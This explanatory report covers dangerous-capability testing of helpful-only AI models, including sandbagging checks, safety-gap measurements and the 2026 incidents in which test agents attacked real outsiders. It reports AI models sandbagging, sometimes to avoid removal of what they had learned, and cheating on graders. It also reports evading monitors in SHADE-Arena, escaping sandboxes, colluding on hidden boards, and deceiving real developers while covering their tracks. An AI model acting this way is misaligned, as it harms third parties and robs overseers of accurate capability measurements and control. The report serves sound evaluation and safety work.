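As a remedy, Khursheed and colleagues wrote a constitution, a document describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act. It covers cases that simple compliance training leaves open, such as what to do when a system prompt tells the model to refuse. They added conversations about the constitution to the training, and a second model judged the answers against it during reinforcement learning. In another variant, they also trained the model on synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts based on the constitution.

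Both variants clearly improved on plain compliance training. The models showed less emergent misalignment and rarely disowned their harmful answers. They were better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers, while compliance with harmful requests stayed high. To check whether the misalignment was only hidden, the researchers asked about power-seeking straight after a series of harmful requests. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed far below the level in other helpful-only models.

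After this training, the models still often supported users' delusions, even though the researchers had trained specifically against this. They also showed more misalignment when prompted to answer without reasoning first. They were colder too, though this hardly matters in a weapons test. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, many helpful-only models answered the question and ignored the bereavement, although a system prompt asking for compassion partly restored their sympathy.

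Training on synthetic documents made sandbagging worse. Models trained this way underperformed on arithmetic significantly more often than ordinary models or the other helpful-only models, especially when the prompt gave them a goal. They occasionally did so when the prompt gave no goal, after inventing one in their reasoning, such as getting deployed or preventing the removal of what they had learned.

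These models had the most consistent helpful-only character, but using them for a capability evaluation would be a mistake, because sandbagging makes a model score below its real capability. The variant trained only on conversations about the constitution seems safer for this purpose. It still needs checking, because the researchers had to specify each good behaviour separately, and a constitution can't cover a fault that its writers haven't thought of.

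### Faults that grow with further training

A developer can use a helpful-only model without knowing about a serious fault in it, as OpenAI did. Wang and colleagues gave 44 open-ended prompts to the helpful-only GPT-4o that OpenAI used for internal evaluations, and a grader judged 7% of the responses misaligned. In about half of those responses, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. The researchers had not known about this behaviour and thought it probably came from the helpful-only training, which had included requests about self-harm.

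Further training on harmless human-written answers then made the problem up to three times as common. Testers often fine-tune a model to bring out its full ability, so a model that passes its checks on arrival may fail them afterward.

The team's experiment with o3-mini is consistent with this. They used reinforcement learning to reward both the ordinary and the helpful-only version for wrong answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became misaligned, the helpful-only version substantially more so. The experiment measured the models after this training, so it does not show that a helpful-only model is misaligned from the start, although it is sometimes interpreted that way.

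The result also depended on the training method. When the team instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples of bad advice, the ordinary and helpful-only versions became about equally misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own answers. Testers who use reinforcement learning for elicitation therefore have more reason to repeat the checks than those who fine-tune on written examples.

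Emergent misalignment of this kind can be easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to return a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code to a misalignment score of 0%. That model had been through safety training, however, and a helpful-only model may not recover as easily.

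### An acceptance checklist

Most of the following checks compare the helpful-only model with an ordinary one, so an outside tester should ask for both. Anthropic says it has external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

| Check | What a failure looks like | Results it would spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful prompts | Refusals or evasive answers, perhaps in only one subject or late in a conversation | Scores in that subject, which come out too low, especially on long tasks |
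| Equal scores on harmless tasks | The model does worse than the ordinary version, or agrees with obvious errors | All capability scores, and trials in which beginners rely on the model's advice |
| Signs of sandbagging | Scores drop when a label or prompt gives the model a reason to do badly | Any claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Response to system prompts | The model ignores the test's instructions, or puts a stray goal ahead of the task | Tests of agents, and tests that need the model to play a role |
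| Closeness to the release candidate | The model comes from a different snapshot, or someone has compressed it | Any claim about the product that the public will get |

#### Compliance

The prompts used to check for refusals should come from the subject under test, because the refusals that remain vary by subject. In the risk report's check of its reduced-refusal model, Anthropic found almost no refusals, with rare exceptions involving suicide methods and the handling of model weights. Those exceptions wouldn't matter to a biology team, but they would matter to a team testing whether an agent can copy its own weights, despite the model's high overall compliance rate.

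Small refusal rates also add up over a long task. If a model has a 2% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, and any refusal ends the run, about a third of runs will fail for that reason. The check should therefore include some full-length tasks and some conversations in which the tester asks follow-up questions about a harmful answer. It should use the same reasoning settings as the real test.

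#### Harmless tasks

To check whether removing refusals has damaged the model, testers can give both versions the same harmless questions in the subject, such as ordinary virology or routine programming. They need a fair number of questions, because if each version gets a different set of 500 and scores around 70%, the margin of error on the difference is nearly six points. Using the same questions for both versions usually narrows that margin.

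An ordinary benchmark won't show whether a model agrees too readily with its user, so testers should also plant errors in their prompts. They might describe a laboratory procedure with an obvious mistake and ask for the next step. If the ordinary version corrects the mistake and the helpful-only version doesn't, a trial of the helpful-only version with beginners will probably understate how much the released model could help them, since beginners make many such mistakes.

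Tests with software tools should also compare how often the helpful-only model and the original model make up information. Anthropic found that its reduced-refusal model did this slightly more often, mainly when tools or data were missing or broken. The model was also much more permissive when grading other models' responses to harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't generally use it as a grader, and testers shouldn't use helpful-only models as graders either.

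#### Sandbagging

Anthropic calls sandbagging its primary concern with these models and says it is hard to test for directly in many domains. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes one of the more promising test designs. A model does harmless tasks, first in plain form and then with a note presenting each one as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The tasks are the same, so a lower score with the note suggests that the note caused the drop.

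For the labelled round, the researchers keep only the questions the model answered correctly in the plain round. Testers who copy this design should add a second plain round. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time will get about 10% of the selected questions wrong on any repeat, with or without the label, and without a second plain round those errors would look like sandbagging. The researchers also leave out runs in which the model gave no answer, so testers should count those separately in case they are refusals.

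A model that no longer refuses may still give less complete answers to some users, and short-answer questions can miss this. In *Model Organisms of Sandbagging in the Wild*, researchers rewrote 494 medical questions to suggest that the user was a bad person, while asking the same thing. Models gave shorter answers with fewer points, though the points they made were no less accurate. Open-weight models altered not to refuse showed similar results. On multiple-choice questions about weapons, the researchers found no fall in accuracy once the model had answered in the right format. The effects were small and inconsistent, and the researchers aren't sure that they count as sandbagging. Still, a model could lose points this way on a test that asks for a complete written plan, so the check should include some long answers.

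Testers should also read the transcripts of the dangerous-capability tests, or have another model grade them. Anthropic had a Claude model grade 1,000 transcripts, some from a helpful-only snapshot, for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts in which a helpful-only version was tested on whether it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If 0.6% of all the transcripts had contained sandbagging that the grader could recognise, a sample of 500 would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time.

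The main weakness is that the grader may not recognise sandbagging. As thezvi paraphrases it, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag regularly without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. He doubts that this will last and expects it to fail when the stakes are highest. According to the risk report, the reduced-refusal model often wrote in its reasoning only that a request was harmful, then answered it anyway. Such reasoning is a poor guide to whether the answer was the model's best effort.

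A developer can also compare scores from different points in training, which gives evidence that doesn't rely on what the model writes. Anthropic says it would probably investigate if a model's scores on risky tasks peaked early in fine-tuning and then slowly declined for no clear reason. Outside testers rarely have enough training snapshots to make this comparison themselves, but they can ask to see the scores.

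#### System prompts

A helpful-only model that keeps helping after a system prompt tells it to refuse has technically disobeyed an instruction. This is harmless in a test of biology knowledge, but it matters when the test depends on the model keeping to a restricted role. Agents also get their limits from instructions, such as which computers they may attack, and an agent that ignores those limits can cause damage outside the test.

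Khursheed and colleagues found that their models could follow other system prompts, so a model that doesn't refuse on command may still follow other instructions. The most useful check is to run the exact prompts from the planned evaluation on harmless versions of its tasks. Testers should also remove any background goal that the task doesn't need, because the helpful-only Opus 4.5 readily sacrificed accuracy to one. Anthropic found its own variant similarly pliable. It cooperated significantly more than the production model with system prompts in which it had already copied its weights out of the company.

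#### Closeness to the release candidate

The developer should state in writing which snapshot the helpful-only model came from and what training the release candidate has had since. Anthropic's risk report is unclear about the origin of its reduced-refusal model. The introduction to the assessment calls it a version of Opus 4.5, while the heading above the results calls it Opus 4.6.

Testers can then run the helpful-only model and the release candidate on the same harmless tasks. If the release candidate does better, the helpful-only scores probably understate what the product could do without its safeguards. Similar scores are reassuring only about the abilities tested, because late training may have improved others.

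Altered open-weight models need an additional check because people often compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and compression can also change scores. The 26-billion-parameter comparison in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* used compressed copies from two different makers, so some of any gap between the original and altered models could come from the compression. Compressing both models in the same way avoids the problem.

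#### When a model fails

How much a failure matters depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Testers can accept a few refusals and report them if the model would still fall below the capability threshold with every refused task counted as a success. If the model scores close to the threshold, even a small gap in compliance could change the conclusion.

More compliance training is reasonable when refusals are the only problem, but the testers then need to repeat the other checks, since Khursheed and colleagues saw misalignment grow with this kind of training. For hacking tests, the release model with its classifiers off may be a simpler substitute. Suspected sandbagging is harder to work around. High scores from a model suspected of it still count, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, but testers shouldn't use its low scores to claim that the release is safe until they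 have found another explanation for the drop.

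## Measuring dangerous capabilities with safeguards removed

Testers run a capability evaluation without safeguards to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They choose which versions of the model to test, switch off any filters, and try to get each version to perform as well as it can. They then read the transcripts to learn why runs failed, and compare the score with the threshold. A mistake at almost any of these steps makes the model look weaker than it is.

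### Choosing the snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Developers start testing on earlier snapshots because waiting for the last one would leave little time for slow work such as trials with biologists. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots, several that had been through safety training, and the final release candidate.

Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to test according to whether refusals would interfere. It used the earlier helpful-only version for expert red teaming, for automated tests on known biological weapons, and for uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work. It used the final model for automated tests relevant to novel weapons, because that model would attempt those tests without refusing.

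The final model attempted those tasks because they are harmless but need some of the same skills as dangerous ones. In one, it studied measurements of RNA sequences and designed better sequences. In another exercise, biologists used it to plan a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered disease. With tests like these, evaluators don't have to assume that a helpful-only snapshot is as capable as the finished model, but they do have to assume that skill at the harmless task carries over to weapons. Anthropic calls the RNA test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient".

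A sensible plan tests both a helpful-only model and the release candidate. The helpful-only snapshot should come from as late in training as possible, and evaluators should run the release candidate on every task it does not refuse.

### Filters off, tools on

Testers should confirm that every answer came from the model they meant to test. The switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 can also happen on the API if the programmer opts in, but the response then records the switch. Filters also block some harmless work. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it tried to reduce false alarms.

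The next step is elicitation, and the amount of time and material that testers give the model can change the result a lot. In the RNA test, Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then ran a second version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports from earlier attempts by an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 all improved on every measure except prediction accuracy across the full set of sequences. Their weights were the same in both rounds, so the first round understated what they could do.

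Giving a model extra data doesn't always raise its score. Another test asked models to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. In some runs, the models also received training data from a different type of the virus. Several older Claude models did worse with this data than by reasoning alone, while Mythos 5's score held steady. Testers who ran only the set-up with the data would have underrated those older models, so it is worth running several set-ups and keeping the best result.

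Measured capability also depends on the prompt. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can finish a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. With the standard prompt, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. An automated search for a better prompt raised its success rate to 9.2%, not far from the 14.4% it reached when its reasoning was hidden from the monitor. Anthropic also fine-tuned the model on examples of successful sabotage, which helped less and made it decline the side task more often. The near-zero score from the standard prompt was too low, and fine-tuning alone would have corrected only part of the error.

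In expert trials, what a model can do depends heavily on the people using it. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 got more out of it the more they already knew. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and often several rounds of revision. Participants should therefore resemble the attackers the trial is meant to assess, because a panel of professors is a poor guide to what a beginner could do, and testers can't judge what a state laboratory could do from a panel of beginners.

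Outside testers often have little time for this work. METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access to Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The EU Code suggests twice as long for most tests, although its figure also covers design and analysis. METR calls its evaluation preliminary. A low score from a short test is less informative than a high one, because it might have risen with more time.

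Finally, testers have to decide how many attempts to allow. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Repeated attempts help attackers who can tell which one worked, as they usually can with attack code, but help much less when each attempt has to be tested in a laboratory. In the RNA test, Anthropic averaged eight attempts and compared the result with 57 human participants. On sequence design, Mythos 5's average beat the 75th percentile of participants but not the best participant, while one of its eight attempts beat them all. Testers should report both the average and the best run, and the test plan should specify in advance which one the developer will compare with the threshold.

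### Reading transcripts for false failures

A failed run is evidence that the model lacks a capability only if the model tried properly and its tools worked. Testers have to read the transcripts to check this, because a refusal, a broken tool and a wrong answer all get the same score.

While preparing the tests for Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed tool errors that had gone unnoticed in its earlier biology tests of Opus 4.8. The corrected scores differed only slightly, but the same kind of error could easily end a run on a longer task.

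Scoring can also make a model look less capable than it is. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one but 0.77 on the other, where Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. In the transcripts, Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earn points under the marking scheme, which seems to explain the lower score. Anthropic did not regard the drop as a real loss of ability. Rerunning the task with instructions to include every step would be a simple way to check.

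Refusals and half-hearted attempts are harder to find, because a model can hold back without saying so. Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 transcripts for signs of either, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version's biology tests. A researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a set level. In six, the helpful-only model had considered refusing and then made a full attempt. In two, it had decided not to try too hard to get genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. In the last, a model had turned down a trick that would have made its program look faster than it was, which is honest behaviour rather than sandbagging.

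Anthropic thinks these lapses probably didn't significantly affect its conclusions. That seems right for the biology results as a whole, since the grader found such behaviour in fewer than 0.5% of the helpful-only transcripts and the most important tests weren't the kind that would lead the model to hold back. It is less convincing for the screening task, where the helpful-only model produced workable designs for only 2 of 10 pathogens and part of that low score could reflect lack of effort. However, Anthropic points out that designs that evade screening better also tend to assemble worse, so holding back may not have lowered the model's score.

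### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 hacking tasks and has decided in advance that a model that solves 50 of them crosses the threshold. The ordinary model, with its refusal training, refuses 40 tasks and solves 36 of the other 60. It could have solved anywhere from none to all of the refused tasks, so its true ability is between 36 and 76. A helpful-only version then attempts all 100 and solves 58.

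| How the developer counts | Score | Conclusion at a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, refusals count as failures | 36 | Below the threshold |
| Ordinary model, refused tasks left out | 60% (36 of 60) | Above the threshold |
| Ordinary model, refusals count as successes | 76 | Above the threshold |
| Ordinary model, full range | 36 to 76 | Undecided |
| Helpful-only model | 58 | Above the threshold |

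Counting refusals as failures would have led the developer to treat a model as safe when it had crossed the threshold. Leaving out the refused tasks gives nearly the right answer here, but only by chance. If the helpful-only version solved the same 36 tasks as the ordinary one, it also solved 22 of the 40 refused tasks, or 55%, so those tasks were about as hard as the rest. A model that refuses mainly the most serious requests may well be refusing the hardest ones, and then the 60% score from leaving them out would be too high.

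A developer needs a helpful-only model only when the threshold falls inside the range, as it does here. If the threshold were 80, the ordinary model would fall short even if it could solve every task it refused. If the threshold were 30, the ordinary model would already have crossed it.

The range is also a useful check on the helpful-only model. If that model had solved only 25 tasks, fewer than the 36 the ordinary version solved, the developer should have suspected that removing the refusals had damaged it.

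A score of 58 is close to 50. If the 100 tasks are a sample of those an attacker might attempt, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and the true figure could be 48. More tasks would narrow the margin. Until someone runs them, the developer should act as though the model has crossed the threshold, because missing a dangerous model is usually worse than putting too many safeguards on a harmless one.

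### Comparing scores with a threshold

Developers rarely define a capability threshold as a number of tasks completed. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. No benchmark measures either threshold directly, so Anthropic sets a level of "notable capability" for each test and weighs the results together.

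The tests can give conflicting evidence. Experts average 0.221 on a set of virology questions that include images, and the helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 0.56. In the crop-disease exercise, two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest single piece of evidence that the model had crossed the second threshold, CB-2. With only three teams of each kind, the exercise can't rule out that specialists still have a moderate advantage. However, reviewers across several trials found that the model rarely had new ideas of its own and often went ahead with plans in which it had already spotted flaws. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near CB-2 but had not crossed it.

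This judgement may well be right, but an outsider can't reproduce it from the scores. Developers could make such decisions easier to check by writing down, before the tests, which combination of results would count as crossing the threshold.

### When snapshots disagree

Anthropic bases its final decision on the release candidates' abilities and on trends during training. Its subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. The company gives no formula for cases where one snapshot scores above a benchmark and another scores below it.

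The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five snapshots each have a true score of 50, with independent random errors of about 5 points, the highest measured score will be around 56 on average. Testers should therefore run the best snapshot again on fresh tasks and use the second result. If that snapshot still beats the release candidate, they should look for a reason, such as refusals or a fault in late training, before they accept the release candidate's lower score.

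Developers seldom publish scores for both versions on the same tasks, though it would help if they did. The clearest case in Anthropic's 2026 reports is still the influence-campaign test of Opus 5. Anthropic later ranked the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 above Opus 5 on this test and slightly below Mythos 5.1. Presumably it compared helpful-only versions of all three, because the fully trained Opus 5 had refused the work.

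### The safety gap in open-weight models

Outside researchers can test both versions of an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because they can remove the refusals themselves. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) released software that removes refusals and tests the model before and after. They tried it on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families.

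Their measure has two parts. The compliance rate is the share of dangerous open-ended questions that the model answers, out of about 1,100 on biology, chemistry and hacking. Accuracy is the share that it gets right on a separate set of multiple-choice questions, which cover related knowledge but are harmless in themselves. The product of the two is the model's "effective dangerous capability":

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

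The safety gap is this figure after refusals are removed minus the figure before. To measure accuracy, the software takes the answer letter the model gives the highest probability, so it gets a usable answer even if the model would have refused in writing.

The table shows biology results before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The last two columns are products of the published rates, rounded after multiplication.

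| Model | Accuracy, before / after | Compliance, before / after | Effective capability, before / after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% / 57% | 2% / 58% | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% / 67% | 3% / 70% | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% / 73% | 0% / 73% | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% / 82% | 18% / 78% | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% / 85% | 3% / 80% | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |
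| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% / 45% | 74% / 51% | 0.38 / 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% / 67% | 75% / 79% | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% / 75% | 43% / 98% | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% / 82% | 20% / 95% | 0.16 / 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% / 84% | 21% / 92% | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size. The overall trend is clear, but there are exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model because it refused less to begin with, and the gap is about the same for the two largest Qwen models.

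Except in the smallest Qwen, accuracy hardly changes when the safeguards are removed, so refusal training had left the models' knowledge in place and only stopped them from sharing it. Effective capability stays close to zero in four of the five original Llama models, but in the stripped versions it doubles between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. A developer who tested only the original models would have missed that increase in danger.

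The gap between the original model's score and the stripped model's score can widen because the stripped model has become more dangerous or because the original has become better at refusing. Both happened in Qwen. Between the 1.5B and 72B models, the score after fine-tuning rose by 0.24 and the score before it fell by 0.33, so better refusals account for more than half of the gap's growth. A developer who wants to know how much harm a model could do should look at the stripped model's score rather than the gap.

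Even that score can be well above zero for a model that knows nothing. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so such a model would get about 25% right by guessing. If it also complied with every request, its effective capability would be 0.25, not far below the smallest Llama's 0.33.

Dombrowski and colleagues call the measure only a proxy. They would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could be a security risk. The product may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They also caution that two model families are too few to show a general pattern, and that the models they tested had fairly limited safeguards. Models designed to resist tampering might show a different gap, though they cite work that found such protections brittle.

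The method used to remove refusals also affected the results. Most fine-tuned models gave worse answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, even though their multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The weight edit used to create abliterated models left answer quality about the same. A tester who relied only on multiple-choice scores would have missed the damage, and might then have attributed poor performance on longer tasks to the model's lack of ability.

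Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, its compliance with dangerous biology questions rose from 0% to 86%. A company that adapts an open model for ordinary customers may therefore end up with something close to a helpful-only model, so it should repeat the refusal tests after its own training.

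### Harmful fine-tuning as a worst case

The fine-tuning in the toolkit taught models to comply but didn't teach them any biology, as the flat accuracy figures show. An attacker with money, data and a copy of the weights could also train the model on the dangerous task itself. A developer can estimate what such an attacker could achieve by doing this training first, under tight security, and then testing the resulting model's capabilities. OpenAI did a study of this kind in 2025, fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models for harm.

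This is a stronger test than removing refusals, because it also covers abilities the model doesn't have yet but could easily learn. It is the right worst case for open weights, and for stolen weights if the thief is well funded. It would overstate what customers could do with a model that they can use only through a filtered API and can't fine-tune.

The test also leaves the developer with a model that may be more dangerous than any it plans to release, and that needs stronger protection as a result. A reassuring result can also mislead if the developer's data is poor or the training damages the model, because a determined attacker might do better. SHADE-Arena gives reason for caution, since it found that fine-tuning a model for sabotage worked less well than improving its prompt.

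### Scores that are too low or too high

Testers should therefore treat a capability score as a lower bound unless they have found cheating or some other source of inflation. Anthropic more or less concedes this about Mythos 5, since it expects better prompts and software to reduce two of the weaknesses its biology testers reported, invented citations and losing track of constraints over long sessions. Sandbagging could lower a score further. A developer can allow for underestimated scores by setting its threshold for action below the capability level it considers dangerous, so that a few extra points from better elicitation don't make a safe release unsafe.

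Cheating, by contrast, inflates a score. A model might find the answer key online, or tamper with the program that marks its work, and get credit for a task that it can't do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs across five models. At these rates, the model would cheat in about 8 to 14 of the 100 runs in the worked example. If all of those runs had counted as successes, the helpful-only model's score without cheating would be between 44 and 50 rather than 58, and the developer might have reached the wrong conclusion about the threshold.

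Marking every suspect run as wrong would overcorrect, because the model may have been able to solve the task in the intended way. When Anthropic rechecked Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a harmless test of web research, it identified 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. For the single-agent version, Anthropic just marked three such answers as wrong, which is quicker but may have been too harsh.

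Tests can overstate real-world danger even when nobody cheats. Anthropic gives less weight to impressive test results because, it says, models tend to do worse in practice than on well-specified tasks. It also couldn't check in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. Overstating a danger is less worrying than missing an ability, since it leads to more protection than necessary, but the extra filters still block some researchers.

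A developer could not use any of these corrections to measure how well its safeguards work. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B have similar effective capabilities in biology, but with their refusal training intact, the 70B model answered 18% of the dangerous questions and the 405B model answered 3%.

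## Agents that act out of bounds when safeguards are off

Safeguards protect people outside a test as well as the users of a product. When testers switch off a hacking agent's filters to measure its full ability, they need some other way to keep it from attacking real computers. In July 2026, the UK's AISI, OpenAI and the testing company Irregular each found that agents in their tests had acted against outsiders. The incidents also raised the question of whether misbehaviour in a test without safeguards is evidence about the product that customers use.

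### The AISI incident

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent tries to break into. From 25 to 28 July, it compared a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In each run, the agent had to get through the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* calls both choices common practice in tests of frontier models. It mentions the models' alignment training but not its removal, so AISI seems to have tested models with their classifiers off rather than helpful-only variants.

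On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

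| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but that is only a rough guide to how often it would do so again, because the runs affected each other. One agent publicly posted account details and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another company's agent had left in the open, according to OpenAI (2026). Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs separately exposed attack tools on the test machines to the public internet.

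The most serious case began when a Mythos 5 agent mistook two outside software developers for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code into their project, created fake identities to vouch for the code, and sent deceptive messages to real people. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

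AISI gives four main reasons for the behaviour:

- The agent was persistent. It kept looking for a way to finish the task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules.
- The internet was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.
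- The instructions had a gap. The prompt named the networks that the agent could attack and several systems that it couldn't, but did not say how the agent could use the internet or forbid it to deceive people.

AISI doesn't accept the faulty prompt as a full explanation of the incident, because in some runs agents acted out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. If the prompt did fully explain it, the incident would be mostly a mistake in test design.

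AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes. It would control internet access more tightly and require staff to justify granting it. It would monitor evaluations live and be able to block out-of-scope actions. It would also design evaluations assuming that a capable model may exceed its remit, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing.

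### Hugging Face and Irregular

Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal hacking evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' cyber safeguards for that test too. The company first explained that the agents had been retrieving answers to the benchmark, according to The Indian Express. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

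Irregular, which runs simulated attacks for several AI developers before they release a model, had tests go wrong because of setup mistakes. One scenario used a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain, which the staff who chose the name didn't know. The test environment also had internet access that Irregular hadn't intended. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site, and some got into its production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

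Anthropic found four incidents, across seven runs and four models, in tests that one outside partner had built. In each case, the filters were off and the prompt stated that the agent had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training and found no other case as serious.

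AISI opened the internet connection on purpose, Irregular left one open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. Better network controls would have helped in all three cases, but weak controls don't explain why the agents acted as they did once they got out.

Irregular thinks its incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. Anthropic initially took a similar view, and in July described its first three cases as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that description in September. After further experiments, it attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

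### Whether the conduct carries over to the product

AISI and the developers all stress that the public can't access the models in the configurations that misbehaved. OpenAI said its two cases occurred under conditions that "did not reflect ordinary deployment". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had combined internet access with disabled classifiers.

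This is a good argument about harm. Anthropic tested its safeguards on its three main incidents and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked two. A member of the public who gave Fable 5 the same task would therefore have been very unlikely to get the same result.

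The argument is much weaker when applied to the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so the public product runs on the model that tried to deceive the two developers. A classifier can block an action, but it doesn't make the model less inclined to attempt it. Testing with the classifiers on probably wouldn't have revealed the inclination either, because they would have stopped the hacking exercise before the agent had any reason to go beyond it.

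The risk to customers depends on whether the same inclination appears in work that the classifiers don't cover. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but it had already seen milder forms of both faults in other settings. In a business simulation, Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used its access to a computer's running programs to look for users' credentials. A filter designed to catch hacking could easily miss the price-fixing. These incidents therefore matter more to customers who leave an agent to work alone for hours on company business than to those who use the model to answer questions.

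Vetted partners or a developer's own staff may also use a configuration that isn't public. AISI warns that capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings could exceed their authority without anyone intending misuse. OpenAI's safety plan for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, similarly treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to serious harm, and requires safeguards against both.

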